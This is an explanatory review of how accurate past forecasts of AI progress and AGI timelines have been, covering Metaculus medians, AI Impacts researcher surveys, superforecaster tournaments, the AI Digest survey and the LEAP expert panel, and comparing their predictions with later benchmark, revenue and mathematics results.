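Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested whether the crowd's forecasts were too early or too late, which Metaculus's staff did not do. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had commissioned the tournament in 2019, with prize money for good forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto used the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed to new forecasts.

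To measure bias, Prieto looked at where the true value fell in the forecast distribution. For example, if the crowd gave a 70% chance that the best score on a benchmark would be below 80%, and the best score was exactly 80%, the true value fell at the 70th percentile. This was above the median, so the crowd had expected too little progress. He reversed the scale for questions where lower numbers meant more progress.

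One such result proves nothing, because 30% of true values should land above even a perfect crowd's 70th percentile. Over many questions, though, the percentiles at which the true values land should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 if the crowd is perfect. The crowd was late if they bunch up in the top half, and early if they bunch up in the bottom half.

Across all 69 questions, the spread was even enough that a statistical test found no bias. But this was because errors in different categories cancelled out:

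| Category | Example of a question | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine-learning test | Late |
| Computing power | Total power of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Early |
| Publications | Number of new papers in one area of machine learning | Early |
| Economic indicators | Market value of certain technology companies | Slightly early, but could be chance |

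One interpretation, which Prieto suggested but had good reason to doubt, is that AI improved surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the wider world lagged behind. The fastest supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and some have no GPUs, the chips used for AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Forecasts of chip prices were wrong partly because the pandemic disrupted supply and cryptocurrency miners bought so many chips. The benchmark questions are the most closely related to AGI, and on those the crowd expected slower progress than occurred.

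When the crowd overestimated, it was often wrong by a lot. More true values fell below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th percentiles. If the crowd had been well calibrated, four times as many would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

Prieto also measured accuracy with a version of the log score that compares each forecast with a flat one, in which every value in the range is equally likely. A score of zero means the forecast was no better than the flat one, and higher scores are better. The average score at closing was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's questions of this type. If the logarithms are base 2, the crowd typically gave the true value about 1.6 times as much probability as a flat forecast, compared with 4.5 times on the site as a whole.

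About 70% of the scores were positive, which is better than it sounds. Even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats a flat one only two-thirds of the time, because unlikely totals such as 3 or 12 sometimes come up. The comparison with 2.17 may also be a little unfair, since many of the AI questions closed more than a year before the answer was known. But Prieto found that scores were no worse on questions with a longer wait, which weakens that objection.

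More forecasters didn't help either, at least between 25 and 100 per question. In a smaller tournament in 2019 and 2020, a group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts scored an average of 1.766 on 11 questions. Perhaps who forecasts matters more than how many people do, but the questions were few and different.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a newer result from a different crowd, the people who answered an AI Digest survey about 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. This group did not share any tendency the Metaculus crowd may have had to underestimate benchmarks and overestimate economic effects, so correcting today's forecasts by the errors of 2023 would be a mistake.

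### The median dates since 2020

The weak and strong AGI questions are still open, but their medians have moved a great deal:

| Date of the forecast | Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | — |
| August 2020 | 2032 | — |
| October 2021 | 2047 | — |
| Spring 2022, before the fall | 2042 | 2057 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | — |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | — |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | — |
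| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | — |
| 24 March 2023 | About 2025 | About 2033 |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Late 2024 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| Start of 2025 | — | July 2031 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | — | November 2033 |
| Early 2026 | April 2028 | April 2033 |
| Spring 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
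| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The swings before 2022 are hard to interpret. The weak question began with about 20 forecasters (The Decoder, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*), so a few newcomers could move the median by years. The August 2020 low came three months after the GPT-3 paper. A commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) wondered whether the median then rose because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4.

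### The fall of 2022 and 2023

In April 2022 the weak median fell by about ten years. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called this the sharpest correction in the question's history and linked it to three announcements. OpenAI had shown DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions. Google had described PaLM, a very large language model. DeepMind had used a model called Chinchilla to show that training smaller models on more data could give better results for the same computing power.

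*The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) records that the median date moved five months earlier in a single afternoon that month. By 19 June it had reached January 2029. In between, DeepMind had published Gato, one neural network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. One forecaster had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in a single system, as the weak benchmark requires. After Gato, that forecaster changed their prediction from 2034 to 2026.

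ChatGPT made little difference to the weak median at first. The median was 2028 at the end of October 2022, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and was still in late 2027 nine days after ChatGPT came out. By 24 March 2023, ten days after the release of GPT-4, it was about two years away, according to *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*. The strong median fell further. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) reports that it came about a decade closer in the spring of 2022 alone.

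New forecasters may account for some of this. A commenter on Leong's post said that the number of forecasters on the weak question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, fewer than 20 new ones could noticeably shift a median based on 300 people. The 70 newcomers could therefore have caused much of the April fall even if nobody else changed their mind. By mid-2023 there were 747 forecasters, so newcomers could also have caused much of the change over the whole year.

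From April 2022 to March 2023, the weak median also moved almost entirely in one direction, towards earlier dates. The only reversal in the blogger's log came in June and July 2022, when the median date moved about ten weeks later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next, since they could make that change now. The pattern therefore suggests that the crowd reacted too slowly to the news, although a year of genuine surprises would look the same.

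### The slippage and the move back

Between mid-2023 and spring 2026, the Metaculus crowd's median date for weak AGI moved from January 2026 to June 2028. Because the date moved almost as fast as time passed, it stayed between two and three years away for most of that period.

Part of the slippage came from time passing without weak AGI. In late 2024, the quartiles on Anthony's question were 25 December 2025 and 30 March 2032, with a median of 21 October 2027. When December 2025 ended without weak AGI, forecasters could rule out the period that had held the first quarter of the probability. If we fit a smooth curve to the quartiles and median, a forecaster who had learned nothing else would have moved her median to around mid-2029. In early 2026, Longterm Wiki recorded a median of 11 April 2028, more than a year earlier than mid-2029. So the news about AI had, on balance, made the crowd expect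 weak AGI sooner than if only time had passed.

This can't explain much of the strong median's 28-month slip during 2025, because the crowd had presumably given strong AGI little chance of arriving that year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) blamed disappointment with reasoning models, whose training on mathematics and code had not made them much better at messy tasks such as booking a flight. He also thought that more than two-thirds of their improvement came from letting them reason for longer, which would soon become too expensive.

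By July, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, was calling that episode possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he explained that coding agents, starting with Claude Opus 4.5, had become good enough to finish large projects on their own, and that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion in May. He also withdrew part of his argument about cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that AI's cost on one set of tasks stayed at about 3% of a human's even as the tasks got longer, so one reason people had given for expecting AGI later was at least partly wrong.

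The crowd seems to have been slower to change direction than individual researchers. In FutureSearch's sample, everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. The crowd's strong median did move slightly earlier, from November 2033 in January to April 2033 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in late February. But its weak median was still moving later, reaching 23 June 2028 in a spring listing from Metaculus. By the middle of the year, though, the weak median had moved almost ten months earlier and the strong median 27 months earlier. These medians predate GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic.

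### Medians that have already missed

The forum post about inconsistent Metaculus timelines recorded that the median forecast for weak AI was at one time 14 April 2026. The question was still open in Metaculus's mid-2026 listing, and by early December the forecast date was almost eight months past. The forecast was too early unless the committee ruled that an older system had qualified. If the committee accepted Astra, the forecast would have been four or five months early.

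The medians from March 2023 and mid-2023 were also too early. But while a question is open, readers can identify only the forecasts that were too early, because no forecast can be proved too late until the event happens. This makes the crowd's forecasts seem too early overall, which is the reverse of the problem with resolved questions.

The crowd's largest errors were probably forecasts that put weak AGI too late. If weak AGI arrives by the end of 2027, the mid-2023 median of January 2026 will have been at most two years early, but the October 2021 median of 2047 will have been about twenty years late. AI has arguably passed three of the four tests already, and few people would now defend a date in the 2040s for all four. A government that relied on the crowd in October 2021 would have thought it had about 25 years to prepare. Less than two years later, the crowd's estimate of the time remaining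 had fallen to about two and a half years.

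## What surveyed AI researchers predicted, and what happened

Anyone can join Metaculus, whereas AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who publish AI research. It has asked them what they expect in four surveys since 2016. These researchers know the technology better than most forecasters do, but the field's founders also knew it well, and some of them made predictions that were off by decades.

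### Forecasts before the surveys

In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Alan Turing was more cautious, predicting in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute typed conversation. In 2025 Jones and Bergen published the study that showed this most clearly.

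*Is This the Singularity?* recounts a 1993 prediction by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, though his error will be small if superintelligence arrives in the next few years.

People remember these forecasts partly because they were bold, so they probably make the field look worse at forecasting than it was. When Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, the typical answer was that human-level machine intelligence was about fifty years away. That put it around 2022, which was a much better guess than Simon's.

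In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from several decades. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which supports the old saying that AI is always twenty years away. They also reported that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. AI Impacts later found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, in which a column recording how people had reached their predictions was read as recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The study therefore gives no reason to think that expertise is useless here, but it doesn't show that experts are accurate either.

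Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled several groups of experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey in the most detail in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and reached about 18,500 working email addresses. They kept the invitation vague about the topic so that people with strong views on AI's future wouldn't be especially likely to reply. They offered respondents $50, and about 15% (2,778 people) responded.

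For each milestone, respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability. Half get fixed probabilities and say how many years it will take for the chance that the milestone is feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed years and give the chance that the milestone will be feasible within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years.

The researchers then fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, which gives each person a probability for every year. They average the probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three people gave 10%, 40% and 100% for 2047, the average would be 50% and the headline date would be 2047, although none of them gave 50% for that year.

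The researchers predicted when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year. A public success therefore shows only that the task was feasible by that date, and a task that nobody has attempted may already be feasible.

### The date for human-level AI

The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is much harder than the strong benchmark, since it covers every physical task rather than just assembling one model car. Respondents assume that no major disruption slows scientific progress. They also estimate separately when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

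The newest results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 from answers given in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date for all tasks had moved to 2042:

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for all tasks | Years ahead | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 |
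| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The predicted wait until AI can do all tasks shrank by 27 years in the eight years between the first and last surveys, so these forecasts don't fit the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

In 2019, a different team surveyed 296 researchers for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022), who gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2060. The team changed the definition to cover *almost* every task, so the date isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones, but it fits a period when researchers' views hardly changed.

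The December 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. The predicted dates may also be later than people inside the leading companies expect. The survey finds researchers through their publications, and those companies now publish less, so their staff are probably under-represented, as Portfolio notes.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in early October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled a smaller group, 103 researchers who had written AI papers. About 22% said AGI already exists and another 24% expected it within two years, so the median answer was between three and five years. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is far easier than beating every worker at everything. The easier definition must explain some of the difference from 2042. The sample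 is also small, so the poll gives only a rough idea of what researchers think now.

### Forecasts for particular tasks

Nobody can score the forecasts for human-level AI yet, but the surveys also covered narrower tasks, several of which AI has now done. The table converts the surveys' waiting times into approximate years. In the 2023 column, "by 2033" means the pooled forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of doing the task within ten years. A dash means the survey didn't include the task or AI had already done it.

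| Task | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | — | 2019, when the program Pluribus beat top professionals |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | By 2033 | Not done by 2022 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, seeing only the screen | 2022 | By 2033 | DeepMind's AlphaStar came close in 2019 but fell short of this |
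| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | — | About 2023, with GPT-4 |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | — | By 2028 | Probably 2025, judging by what coding agents could do |
| Fine-tune an open language model without help | — | By 2028 | Probably by 2026, judging by AI's share of lab research |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | By 2033 | 2025 |
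| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2060 | 2045 | 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | — | 2050 | September 2026 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | — | 2040 | Not yet |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In October 2023 the pooled forecast was that AI would need 27 years to be able to solve such a problem, but it took less than three. OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The announcement came on the day that the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, which CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* dates to 8 September 2026.

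*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 panel on which a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at about 30% or less.

Only some of the forecasts were too late. The poker forecast was about right. The laundry forecast was too early, and so was the StarCraft forecast if its conditions are taken literally, though DeepMind might have met them if it had kept trying. The largest errors were all in mathematics, where forecasts were at least 24 years too late. These errors shrank between the first survey and the third, as the predicted date for publishable theorems moved 15 years earlier, but that date was still almost two decades too late.

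The surveyed researchers also got the order wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to wire a house five years before it could prove publishable theorems, and ten years before it could solve a Millennium Prize problem. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by the physical, life and social sciences (77). A government that used these answers to decide which workers would need help first would have given programmers low priority.

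The table leaves out most of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey and favours those where AI had a famous success, so it exaggerates researchers' tendency to predict dates that were too late. Looking only at resolved questions had the same effect for the Metaculus crowd. Each task also got only about 250 answers in 2023, from people who may have known little about robots or number theory, so specialists might have done better.

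### All tasks or all occupations?

In every survey, the predicted date for all occupations is more than fifty years later than the date for all tasks. This makes little sense, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, or very nearly every one.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations comes after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents have named a job they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may make complete automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have pictured employers replacing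 their staff, although the instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption.

Whatever the cause, the same population of researchers gave 2047 or 2116 depending on the wording. Today's young workers will probably be alive in 2047 but not in 2116, so quoting only one date affects whether the milestone seems to fall within those workers' lifetimes.

Forecasts also depended on whether the survey gave respondents fixed years or fixed probabilities. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. In the raw answers, respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years, but those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%.

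So most researchers probably don't have a settled date in mind. They come up with an answer when asked, and the form of the question affects it. AI Impacts gives both forms equal weight, which is sensible when nobody knows which is more accurate, but it reports the answers about tasks and occupations separately.

### How pooling changes the headline

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data using different methods. He treated tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and gave them equal weight. He took the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean, and replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass exactly through each person's three points.

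| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method for occupations gave 2110, slightly different from the published 2116.)

The headline forecast moves from 2047 to 2073 almost entirely because it now includes the question about occupations. When Adamczewski analysed the two questions separately, using the median instead of the mean hardly changed the year by which the chance reaches 50%.

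Using the median instead of the mean matters much more for the ends of the forecast. Suppose five people put the chance of full automation by some year at 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 95%. The mean is 32% but the median is only 5%, because the median doesn't depend on how high the top two answers are. For a much later year they might say 5%, 90%, 99%, 100% and 100%. The one low answer reduces the mean to 79%, while the median is 99%. The median forecast therefore starts later and finishes sooner. With the mean, a minority who thought machines might never do every job pushed the date for an 80% chance of automating all occupations to 2843.

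Neither method is clearly right. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement, and chose it mainly for convenience. Another common method, the geometric mean of odds, gives extreme answers more weight. If two people say 1% and 10%, it gives about 3.2%. If the first answer changes to 0.1%, it falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean stays near 5%. But it doesn't work when people answer 0% or 100%, as many respondents did. The choice of curve made very little difference, even though some of the original curves fit poorly. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve implied 99.98%.

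His case for combining the two questions is stronger. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that quoted a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations. Readers of those articles would have thought that researchers expected full automation much sooner than their combined answers implied.

But a more faithful summary of opinion isn't necessarily a more accurate forecast. If AI can do every task by the early 2030s, the combined date of 2073 will have been about 40 years too late, and the date for tasks about 15 years too late. His advice to quote a range, such as 2048 to 2103, would not have helped, since the whole range would also be too late. It would at least have shown readers how unsure researchers were. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 at between 1%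 and 60%.

### What the surveys imply about the gap

The surveys don't ask about the weak benchmark, so they give no direct forecast of the gap. They do have dates for narrower milestones, which we can compare with the 2023 date for all tasks:

| From | To all tasks (2047) | To all occupations (2116) |
|---|---|---|
| AI can research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper (2042) | 5 years | 74 years |
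| AI can prove publishable theorems (2045) | 2 years | 71 years |
| AI can solve a Millennium problem (2050) | −3 years | 66 years |

The negative number can't be right, because a machine that beats people at every task must be able to solve a Millennium problem. Each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks, so the two dates came mostly from different people, and the conflict could easily go unnoticed. As with the Metaculus medians, subtracting one date from the other doesn't give anyone's forecast of the time between them.

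These implied gaps also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted dates for the 32 tasks included in both moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The predicted date for AI to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier. The implied gap between a typical narrow task and full human-level AI therefore shrank by about 12 years. The events of 2023 may have persuaded researchers that one general system would do the remaining tasks.

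The surveys included a direct question about how fast AI would progress once machines could do every task. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The two-year figure was also 10% in 2016 and 2022, and the thirty-year figure had risen only from 50%, even though researchers had greatly changed their forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive.

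The surveyed researchers expected a much slower transition than the Metaculus crowd, whose median forecast puts superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI. The difference is even larger than it looks, because the crowd starts counting from a much easier milestone. A machine that beat human workers at everything would already meet most of Metaculus's definition of superintelligence.

But the question leaves out any speed-up before machines can do every task. METR judged in October 2026 that AI was already causing most of the acceleration it found at Anthropic, while robots still couldn't wire a house. If AI research speeds up that early, much of the explosive progress researchers were asked to imagine could happen before the period the question covers.

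## Superforecasters, expert panels, company leaders and scenario writers

AI Impacts chose its respondents because they publish AI research, whereas superforecasters are selected for their forecasting skill. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government tournament on geopolitical questions in the early 2010s. If their skill carries over to technology, their AI forecasts should have been accurate.

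### Superforecasters before ChatGPT

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, the forecasters expected the best score on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from American high-school competitions, they expected a rise from 7% to 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best score was 50%.

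Progress was faster than both forecasts, but luck partly explains the size of the MATH error. The 50% came from a single Google model, Minerva, whose paper appeared one day before the contest's deadline. Two days earlier, the best published score was about 7%, and the same forecast would have been slightly too high. The timing of one paper doesn't explain the error in the superforecasters' longer-range forecast of 52% by 2025, because AI nearly reached that score three years sooner. Steinhardt had thought even 52% was too high.

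His forecasts were much more accurate the following year. The true scores for July 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile for MMLU, both close to the middle. The superforecasters again forecast progress later than it came, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for four months to forecast AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They worked in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The tournament ended on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

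By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that participants had given to four AI results:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
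| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The benchmark probabilities appear to be the chances each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one. If so, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many benchmarks. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one independent piece of evidence than to four.

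Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

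The experts' advantage on AI may also come partly from expecting more progress than the superforecasters did, and not entirely from knowing more about AI. Climate technology experts also expected more progress than superforecasters on hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and this made them less accurate. They expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

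The tournament also asked when a single system would meet a mix of requirements from the two Metaculus lists. It would have to pass the two-hour Turing test, do well on the academic and programming questions from the strong benchmark, and learn Montezuma's Revenge as in the weak one, but it wouldn't have to build a model Ferrari. According to Hadshar, who wrote up these forecasts with the institute, the superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. On the day the tournament ended, the Metaculus median for the strong benchmark, which does require a robot to build the model car, was 2040.

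Only about 55 people answered that question. It is still open, though probably only the long conversation and the game are left. The superforecasters gave a 5% chance that a system would do all this before 2035, so their forecast will look much too late if one does it in the next few years.

Their worst forecast may have been the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030. Both groups expected it to be only about $100 million to $180 million, but companies were already spending over $100 million on a run in 2023. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post pointed out that the experts had begun with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters, so persuasion made the better-informed group less accurate on this question.

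### A survey about 2025

In late 2024 the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast AI progress over the following year. The 421 people who answered were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
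|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
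| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than those from 2021 and 2022. The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, early on SWE-bench Verified, and late on OSWorld and Cybench. But the FrontierMath result slightly overstates the group's skill, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. That raised the best score from 2% to 24% and made the question much easier for people who answered later.

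Among the benchmarks, respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some had expected labs to avoid publishing high scores, because skill at cyberattacks would attract scrutiny. Respondents made a similar mistake about biological and chemical weapons. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's risk rating in that area would rise from medium to high, and it did.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. Revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, not $4.7 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19 billion.

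People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate. A person's accuracy about next year's scores was therefore a poor guide to whether their long-term view was right. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about existential risks.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, answered a week before the o3 announcement. Her forecasts were too low on FrontierMath, too high on almost every other benchmark, and far too low on revenue, which she put at $17 billion. In January 2026 she made new forecasts, including a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year, measured at a 50% success rate. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she thought her software forecasts were much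 too conservative.

Cotra had also listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of completing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about 20%. In August she scored them with help from two AI models. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI had completed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving every problem in that year's mathematics olympiad. AI had arguably completed one of the harder tasks, producing a publishable mathematics paper, but was still far from able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

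### The LEAP panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Participants give a median and a range, and explain their reasoning in writing.

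The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel that August and later compared its forecasts with events. The results below come from the institute and from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). A dash means neither source gives the group's median.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% | — | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
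| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% | — | — | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by the end of 2030 | 33% | — | — | Reached at the same time |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | — | $90 billion | — | $100 billion by July 2026 |

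The FrontierMath forecast is the clearest miss. AI passed the experts' median for 2030 about four years ahead of time.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming-contest problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the experts' 2030 median just after they had given it. The set had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five. The four leading models had previously solved one each, and three different problems between them, so the jump is less dramatic than it looks. But Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which a few lucky answers can't easily explain. A quarter of the superforecasters had also predicted much more than the experts' median, at least 60% by 2030.

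The panel gave its METR forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The published record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before it closed, METR announced that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasts were for the highest value by the end of the year, so most of the increase that experts expected over eight months came in less than three weeks.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the same survey asked about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was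 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

These dates are far later than the Metaculus median for the strong benchmark, which was late 2030 at around the same time. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so the difficulty of robotics can't explain the later dates. The definition is demanding in other ways, because AI must beat very good professionals in *every* non-physical occupation. Still, AI passed the panel's 2030 forecasts within a year or so, so there is little reason to trust its forecast for 2050.

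Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts on every question. For example, they expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, while experts expected it in 2030. In the 2022 tournament, their date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. Some of the people and questions have changed since then, but the superforecasters seem to have changed their minds more than the experts have.

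### Todd's ranking

Todd concluded in October 2026 that nearly everyone had been late over the previous 18 months. He ranked superforecasters and the public as the latest, followed by AI experts, and said AI company leaders had been slightly early.

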